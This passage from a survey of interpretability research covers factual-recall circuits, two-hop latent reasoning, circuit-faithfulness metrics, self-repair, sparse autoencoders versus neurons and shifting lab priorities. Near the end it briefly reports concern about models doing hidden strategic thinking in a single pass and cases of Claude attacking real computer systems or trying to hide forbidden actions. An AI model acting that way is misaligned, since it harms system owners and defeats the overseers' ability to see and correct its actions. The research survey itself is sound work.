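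The comparison still favours the circuit somewhat, because Zhao and colleagues searched for it with prompts that chain several facts together, so it was likely to include the parts that multi-step questions need. The advantage over CaKE on such questions shrinks in larger models, from 15.5 percentage points in GPT-2 large to 8.5 in GPT-2 XL and 2.9 in GPT-J. Zhao and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and edits to many facts might interfere with one another if the facts share attention heads.

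Direct recall needed far fewer edges than multi-step questions. When only 100 to 300 edges could change, GPT-2 large still gave the new answer to about 62% of direct questions, close to the 65% it reached with 4,000 edges in the main experiment. The circuits that Yao and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium also had about 100 to 300 edges.

*CircuitKIT* now offers both methods, as well as versions of ROME that change only the MLP layers inside a circuit. It also checks whether edits meant to delete knowledge have removed it.

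### Newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its medium version is tiny by current standards. Yao and colleagues started with it partly because their search method was slow. They later updated their published code with EAP-IG, which can search for a circuit in LLaMA2-7B-Chat in three to four minutes on a single graphics card.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) searches for factual-recall circuits in two newer model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. It uses 493 facts from ten domains, each with a single-token answer. To separate the effect of model size from the difficulty of the facts, it compares models both on the facts each one recalls and on the facts that all models in a family recall, a control that the GPT-2 study lacked.

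The GPT-2 circuit probably doesn't carry over part by part to other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports differences even between closely related models. Blocking early MLP layers disrupts recall in Llama 3.1 8B, much as it does in GPT models, while in Llama 3.2 3B the early attention layers matter more. Among the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, a Llama-based one relies on early MLP layers, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-based one relies on both early MLP and early attention layers, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based one gave inconsistent results. Newer models may well have heads that move information from the subject and heads that respond to the relation, but their MLP layers could play a smaller part than MLP 17 does in the France circuit.

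## Recalling one fact to reach another

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs two stored facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Texas, which links the two facts, the bridge entity. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "Texas" first and continue from there. A model that has to answer immediately must find and use the bridge entity within a single pass through its layers. Requiring an immediate answer to a two-hop question is the simplest test of whether a model can chain two knowledge circuits, using the output of one as the input to the other.

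### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a second, more interpretable model to imitate Claude's MLP layers, drew a graph of the features that led to the answer, and sorted these features into groups by hand. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and this group together promote "Austin". A separate path runs directly from Dallas to "Austin", alongside the two-step route.

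The graph describes a model that imitates Claude, so the researchers tested its account on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals, while the group of features that promotes capitals stayed largely the same. When they suppressed that group instead, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. When they activated those features in the original run and suppressed the Texas features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

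If the model had only a direct link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas should have made no difference. But the swap can work even when a shortcut exists. Suppose the two-step route adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 1. After the swap, the two-step route adds 3 to "Sacramento" instead, while the shortcut still adds 1 to "Austin", so in a choice between the two, "Sacramento" has a probability of 0.88. The experiment therefore shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut.

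Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist and don't claim the examples are typical. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The same steps in Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of features from a second model. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high RelP scores. They picked out 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, were particularly meaningful. These neurons fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude.

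| Group | Neurons | Layers (of 0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| "State" | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| "Capital" | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Promote capitals | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Promote "Austin" | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

The labels are approximate. One of the Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the neurons that promote "Austin" responds to words ending in "un".

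The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", they found a factor that changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Because the researchers chose the factor separately for each group, the results show that these neurons can change the answer, but not how much each group contributes at its normal strength.

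They also varied a single neuron in layer 23 across 50 questions about state capitals. For most questions, this alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the bridge entity, the state, was available at the end of the prompt.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a broader test, using 50 two-hop prompts on newer Claude models. In one prompt, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the researchers swapped the Jacobian lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the answer matching the new bridge entity in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

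The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the bridge entity took effect about 17% earlier in the model, so the model apparently uses the bridge before computing the answer. In the trials that failed, the model may have used a shortcut, or a direction tied to a single word may have captured the bridge entity poorly.

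Recalling a single fact seems to depend much less on these representations. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using them, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

### Why the second lookup can come too late

In Llama, the Dallas neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the first Texas neuron is in layer 6, and the neurons that promote "Austin" are in the last two layers. Some order like this is unavoidable because each layer runs only once.

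A transformer runs its layers in order, which limits which facts it can combine. Suppose a model works out in layer 9 that Dallas is in Texas, but stores the capital of Texas only in layer 4. If the prompt contains the word "Texas", layer 4 can look up Austin. If the prompt contains only "Dallas", layer 4 has already run by the time the model identifies Texas. The model can then recall each fact separately, but it can't name the capital of the state Dallas is in unless a layer above 9 also stores the capital. Writing out "Texas" solves the problem, because the new token starts at the first layer and passes through layer 4.

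Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To find when each name appears, they copied a vector from one layer into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, they could first read the bridge entity around layer 8, at the word corresponding to "Imagine", and the answer around layer 17, at the last position. These layers are averages over questions the model answered correctly, excluding the many cases where the method found no name. Across all models and questions, the method found the bridge entity at the word corresponding to "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases.

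Biran and colleagues also collected questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. If late lookups cause these failures, the bridge entity should appear in a later layer than it does when the model succeeds. It did in four of the six models, most clearly in LLaMA 3 8B, where it appeared at layer 11.9 on average for failures and 8.9 for successes. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier for failures.

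The main evidence comes from a method called back-patching, which takes the vector at one position in a later layer, inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer, and lets the model continue from there. The layers after that point run again with the later vector and can retrieve a fact they missed the first time. Depending on the model and the position, back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers. At the last position, it corrected 47% in LLaMA 3 8B and 58% in LLaMA 3 70B, so even the largest model often had the facts it needed but did not combine them in early enough layers.

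These figures are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted an answer as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 combinations, so some of the corrections could be luck. Still, the successful patches at the last position tended to go from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if the missing knowledge is stored in the lower layers.

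Late lookups are probably not the only cause. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a model retrieved the right bridge entity but its higher layers often did not use it.

Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that the models could not have memorised the combined answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. One possible reason is that pretraining presents a fact in many contexts and leaves copies of it in more layers than a short round of fine-tuning does.

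### How often models succeed

Controlled training runs suggest that chaining develops late. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), each prompt contained three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about one person's birth year. Most models scored close to the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Only standard transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. On the one-step version without background text, every model scored at least 99.1%. All the facts were in the prompt, so these failures can't be due to facts stored in the wrong layer.

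Larger commercial models do much better, even with facts they have to recall. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, tests models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Two newer models did better, especially when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

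| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because Gemini's reasoning mode cannot be turned off. The tester used a workaround and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong, but Gemini may occasionally have reasoned without showing it.

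Filler tokens give the model more positions to compute at, but no more layers, so the longest possible chain of steps stays the same. Since filler raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%, a shortage of layers can't have caused all of its errors. The extra positions may let the model try the same lookup several times in parallel.

Opus 4.5 did worse on these questions than the older Opus 4. But it solved two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt listed the possible values for each step in tables and repeated the problem. Matching entries in a table is easier than recalling facts, but this result suggests that Opus 4.5 can carry out several steps in one pass and that its main difficulty is retrieving the facts along the way.

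In 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle with such combinations. One of Gao's test questions is to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). With filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company described that April, supports the same trend. In a passage quoted by the blog monkfrom.earth, the company describes the model's "substantially stronger single-forward-pass reasoning" and warns that this reasoning makes hidden strategic thinking more plausible. The passage is about reasoning in general, so it does not show how much better the model has become at chaining facts.

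### Right answers without the first step

A correct answer to a two-hop question does not prove that the model took two steps. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-2 and TinyLLAMA could still answer some of these questions without the text of the first hop. For example, deleting that text turns "The official currency of the home country of Thierry Mugler is" into "The official currency of Thierry Mugler is", which makes little sense. A model that still gives the right answer evidently does not need the words "home country". They illustrate the effect with one case and give no overall rate, but they report that it was much weaker in a model trained to follow instructions and human preferences.

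The model may be using a shortcut that links Mugler and "currency" directly to the answer, or it may still be taking both steps. The early MLP layers enrich the subject, so the vector at "Mugler" may contain France even without the first hop, and a later layer could use that to find the currency. Deleting the first hop therefore shows that the model can answer without an instruction to look up a country, but it doesn't rule out that the model still looks one up.

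Comparing circuits does not settle the matter either. On average, the two-hop circuits contained 83% of the components in the circuit for the first fact and 70% of those in the circuit for the second, which could mean that the model chains the two facts. But they also contained 71% of the components in circuits for a single merged relation, such as "mother tongue" in place of "the language of the hometown", so the overlap is compatible with both explanations.

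Yao and colleagues edited a model to change Mugler's home country from France to China. When asked for the currency or capital of Mugler's home country, the edited model answered "China". The mover head, which had extracted the right answer before the edit, now extracted the new country. In this case at least, the model did not use the edited fact to look up a second one.

Researchers can also remove questions that a model may be answering without both steps before testing it. Biran and colleagues discarded any question that a model could still answer from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This removed 10–14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The share among correctly answered questions could be much higher, since a model that cannot answer the full question will rarely answer a shortened version. The filter may also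 discard some genuine two-step answers, for the same reason that the Mugler result is ambiguous.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues instead excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data. One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have been trained on many texts that mention both Johansson and the United States, so it could guess the answer without working out the year.

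Such filters make shortcuts less likely, but only an intervention can show which route the model took on a given question. For the Mugler prompt, researchers could replace France with Japan in the middle layers, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. If the answer changed to "yen", the model would be using the country to find the currency, even if the prompt never mentioned a country.

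## How far a circuit depends on the method and the unit chosen

Experiments that delete or swap parts of a model are the strongest evidence for circuits. However, researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model, depending on which parts they change, what they replace them with and how they score the result. Some of this variation is harmless, since a circuit of whole heads and a circuit of single neurons can describe one mechanism at two levels of detail. The more serious problems are analyses that conflict and methods that find a mechanism in a network that has none.

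### One circuit, several scores

In the toy model, the choice of replacement value alone can determine whether a circuit passes a test. Suppose a proposed circuit runs from "France" through the head and the neuron to "French" but leaves out the language value. Researchers test it by replacing the language value that the neuron receives and checking how much of the 1.8 lead of "French" over "Paris" remains.

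| Replacement for the language value | Value | Lead of "French" | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over prompts, half of them about languages | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Value from "The official language of Italy is" | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

All three tests are legitimate, but they measure different things. The Italy test covers only how the model distinguishes France from Italy. Setting the value to zero also tests how the model determines that the answer should be a language, which the proposed circuit leaves out.

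Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in testing a circuit's faithfulness. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, whether to change nodes, edges or whole paths, which replacement values to use, and which token positions to change. They also choose whether to destroy information in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies that the paper compares made the same set of choices.

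Wang and colleagues defined their indirect-object circuit by the connections between heads but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacement values taken from other prompts gave lower scores than average values did. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported therefore depends on their test as well as their circuit. Miller and colleagues found similar results for other published circuits.

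Restoring information is a more lenient test than destroying it. If researchers run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's heads to their clean values, those heads send clean information along all their connections, including those outside the circuit.

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to be precise about what they claim for a circuit, rather than prescribing one correct test, because the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. Yao and colleagues tested the GPT-2 knowledge circuits with a severe ablation, setting the removed connections to zero. Some of the lost recall may be due to the severity of the ablation rather than to missing knowledge.

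### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even with a fixed test, more than one circuit may get the best score. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ties in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They tried both usual strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, and to propose an algorithm and then look for it.

Several circuits each reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation. Several algorithms also passed a test that copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A single algorithm could also match different parts of the network equally well.

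Even a circuit of one neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron outputs a high value only when both of its inputs are high. It computes AND if "high" stands for true, but OR if "high" stands for false, because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. Which interpretation is right depends on how the rest of the network uses the output, not on the neuron's own weights.

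It is uncertain how much this matters in a language model. A tiny network has few possible inputs, so researchers can run few experiments to rule out rival explanations. They can vary a factual prompt in far more ways, but a language model also has far more candidate circuits to rule out.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes of the problem. Methods that only observe a network, such as probes, often leave many explanations that fit the data equally well. Researchers can narrow these down by allowing only simple explanations. Methods that intervene on the network face overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Researchers can address this with more targeted interventions, such as removing two interchangeable heads one at a time and then together.

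### Explanations of random networks

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of statistical tests. Out of 1,000 unrelated measurements, about 50 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

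*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a BERT model with entirely random weights. For 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment with some success. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe result is harder to dismiss, probably because a random network still gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different vectors. The probe can detect the words themselves, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

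The paper cites similar findings for circuit discovery and for learned features. It proposes running the same method on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only one block of the network or use a partly trained checkpoint, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out.

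This danger is smaller when researchers test whether a circuit still produces the right answer, because a randomised GPT-2 would not complete "The official language of France is" with "French". A better control for a knowledge circuit would be a checkpoint from before the model learned the fact. If the same search found an equally neat arrangement of mover and relation heads in that checkpoint, the arrangement would reveal little about how the later model recalls the answer.

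### Backup heads and counterweights

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found behaviour in factual recall similar to that of the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. When they knocked out one attention layer, the effect of another increased. This makes it hard to say which layer is responsible for the answer. The ability is also odd, since no one deletes a model's layers in normal use and spare capacity would seem to waste parameters.

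Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common the effect is. Using a million tokens from Pythia-1B's training data, they replaced each attention head's output with its output on other text, then compared the head's direct effect on a logit with the logit's actual change. If a head directly adds 2 to a logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.5, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 1.5. For many heads in later layers, they found such self-repair on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The repair was incomplete, so replacing a head's output still caused a small but noticeable change.

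Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already at work before the deletion. Suppose a head adds $s = 3$ to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron always adds $1 - 0.5s$. In the intact model, the neuron adds −0.5, for a total of 2.5. Deleting the head sets $s$ to 0, so the neuron adds 1 and the total is 1. The logit falls by 1.5 instead of 3, and the neuron seems to have started compensating after the deletion, although it followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

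A single deletion cannot distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on only when something is missing. So they changed the signal in steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each statement with one that differed in a single detail and had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to

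$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where $m$ is the average of a neuron's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the activation on the partner minus the activation on the original. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner. For each later component $r$, they then fitted a straight line to its contribution to the verdict:

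$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A counterweight is a component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, typically to within 9% of a component's range. A backup that became active only past some threshold would have produced a bend in the line.

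This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair comes from components that constantly oppose each other. The proportion of counterweights may not hold more widely, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false". Of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, seven followed the rule, all as counterweights. The rule doesn't explain the other three.

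The dose scale also shows why the choice of ablation matters. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, then $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$, and setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2. This pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement does.

### Heads, neurons or learned features

The France circuit in GPT-2 medium includes MLP 17 as a single node, but that layer contains 4,096 neurons. Treating the layer as one node shows where part of the recall happens, but not how. The obvious next step is to trace the circuit through individual neurons, though for several years most researchers thought neurons responded to too many unrelated things for this to work. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one such "polysemantic" neuron in a small language model, which responded to academic citations, English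 dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own direction and the directions are 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is active, with strength 1, reading along A's direction gives 1, while reading along B's or C's gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When A and B are both active with strength 1, reading along either one's direction gives 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are rarely active at the same time. It also makes each neuron respond to several features.

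A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions. It rebuilds an activation vector $x$ from a small number of features:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned weights. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total feature activation, which keeps most features at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They mainly studied a set of 4,096 features, but their largest SAE had 131,072. Larger SAEs tend to split one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features depends partly on the SAE size the researchers choose.

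An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, while a transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. Lindsey and colleagues used one to trace how Claude names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They held the attention weights and normalisation fixed for each prompt, which made each feature's effect on the next a simple product. These effects are the edges of an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens through the active features to the output.

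The predicted outputs never match the real ones exactly, so researchers add the difference to the graph as an "error node" to make the graph match the model. This node has no interpretation, but the answer may depend on the information in it. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that a model with a leading SAE inserted into the residual stream at one layer typically predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate is a rough extrapolation, but Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who works on SAEs, broadly agreed. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which could make the loss worse.

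Arora and colleagues avoided error nodes by using the model's own neurons. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, including sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does", not "do". They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, replaced all but the highest-ranked ones with their average activations, and measured the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

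Arora and colleagues attribute part of the apparent advantage of SAE features over neurons in earlier comparisons to two details of method. First, previous researchers had used the numbers in an MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they had computed attributions with integrated gradients, which still gave somewhat larger circuits for neurons than for SAE features. Switching to RelP closed that gap.

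The result covers an easy choice between two forms of a verb, and all the nodes were MLP neurons. It doesn't explain how the attention heads bring the subject's grammatical number to the verb's position.

### The dispute over neurons in 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, rejected the case for superposition that the paper had helped to establish. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

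Cammarata attributes most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role expands to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected an arbitrary mixture of patterns.

The essay also revisits the original evidence. *Zoom In* described a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. This weakens the best-known example of superposition. The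 90% figure for Qwen is less firm. Cammarata calls it preliminary and says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from the company Goodfire, reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLP networks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these networks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though a neuron for Colorado also had a rare role related to tornadoes.

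They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the real activations repaired part of the damage from removing the neuron, 73% of the most that any such substitution could repair.

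Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found further support by looking at neurons' outputs. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The "John" neuron is clean by this standard, even though its inputs are unrelated. In practical tests, individual neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search.

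In the main reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's figure for weak activations comes from one model. The group tested 23 models, allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss, and counted the neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total (21.5% in the largest Gemma 3, compared with 37.9% in the smallest).

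| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's model also has one MLP that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included this MLP, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens before they reach the neurons. The inneratom-ai group has not yet checked this in Goodfire's model.

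These counts limit how much interpretable neurons can help, because no one can follow a computation with 286,000 parts, however clear each part is. The counts don't show that any single neuron is hard to interpret, and the group's own study of neuron labels is still to come. They are also consistent with the 200 neurons in the agreement circuit, since keeping a model's loss low on all text requires far more than choosing between "does" and "do".

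The results may also depend on the texts used in the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests repeating the tests on nonsense, newly invented patterns and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Descriptions that work on ordinary text could fail on the inputs that make a model behave unexpectedly.

### Training a model to have simpler circuits

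Researchers can also train a model whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

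They wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss when everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, because here even a single channel into or out of a neuron counts as a node. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects either kind of opening quote. Another has a positive output for double quotes and a negative output for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and copies the second's as its value, which determines the closing quote.

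Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, so the signal should weaken as the list gets longer. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that long lists would make the full model choose the wrong number of brackets. They did, and they caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for a circuit than a high faithfulness score on the inputs used to find it.

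Sparsity does not guarantee that each unit has one meaning. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried to achieve this with sparse activations, and they used the example of a neuron that is either on or off to explain why it failed. In the example, there are four equally likely features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model cannot tell the other three apart, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Gao and colleagues likewise found that only some of the nodes in their quote circuit had a single meaning across all the training text.

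*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a later post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the models' computations. This can happen because the search method looks for circuits that do the task with few parts, whether or not they do it the way the model does. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting a circuit's nodes severely harmed the model's performance, so those nodes matter, but the full model may use them together with others that the circuit leaves out.

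The method also takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, using learned maps to translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They describe these results as preliminary.

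### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had tried to trace how a model recalls athletes' sports down to its neurons, announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that such goals "still feel far out of reach". They think the field's useful results came from very incomplete knowledge of models. They don't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed, or say that it should stop.

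One research team now recommends judging each project by a task with a measurable result, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with few features. A lower error did not show what an SAE was useful for. The researchers learned more from practical tasks, though some of the results were disappointing. For example, they had expected classifiers based on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, and this proved mostly false.

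Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgency, not the failure of circuit research. Newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading a model's text may reveal less about what it is doing. The team also needs to investigate cases where Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. It is continuing basic research on how models think and generalise, but now at several levels of abstraction.

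## Whether different tasks share circuits

Mapping circuits one at a time is more worthwhile if the same few parts recur across tasks, because what researchers learn from one task then helps them with others. If a model had a separate circuit for every task, the full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

Reports of "reuse" can mean three things. Two tasks may use the same component, such as an attention head. That component may also have the same function in both tasks, such as copying whichever token it attends to. Or the model may use the same algorithm for both tasks, following the same steps whether or not the same components carry them out.

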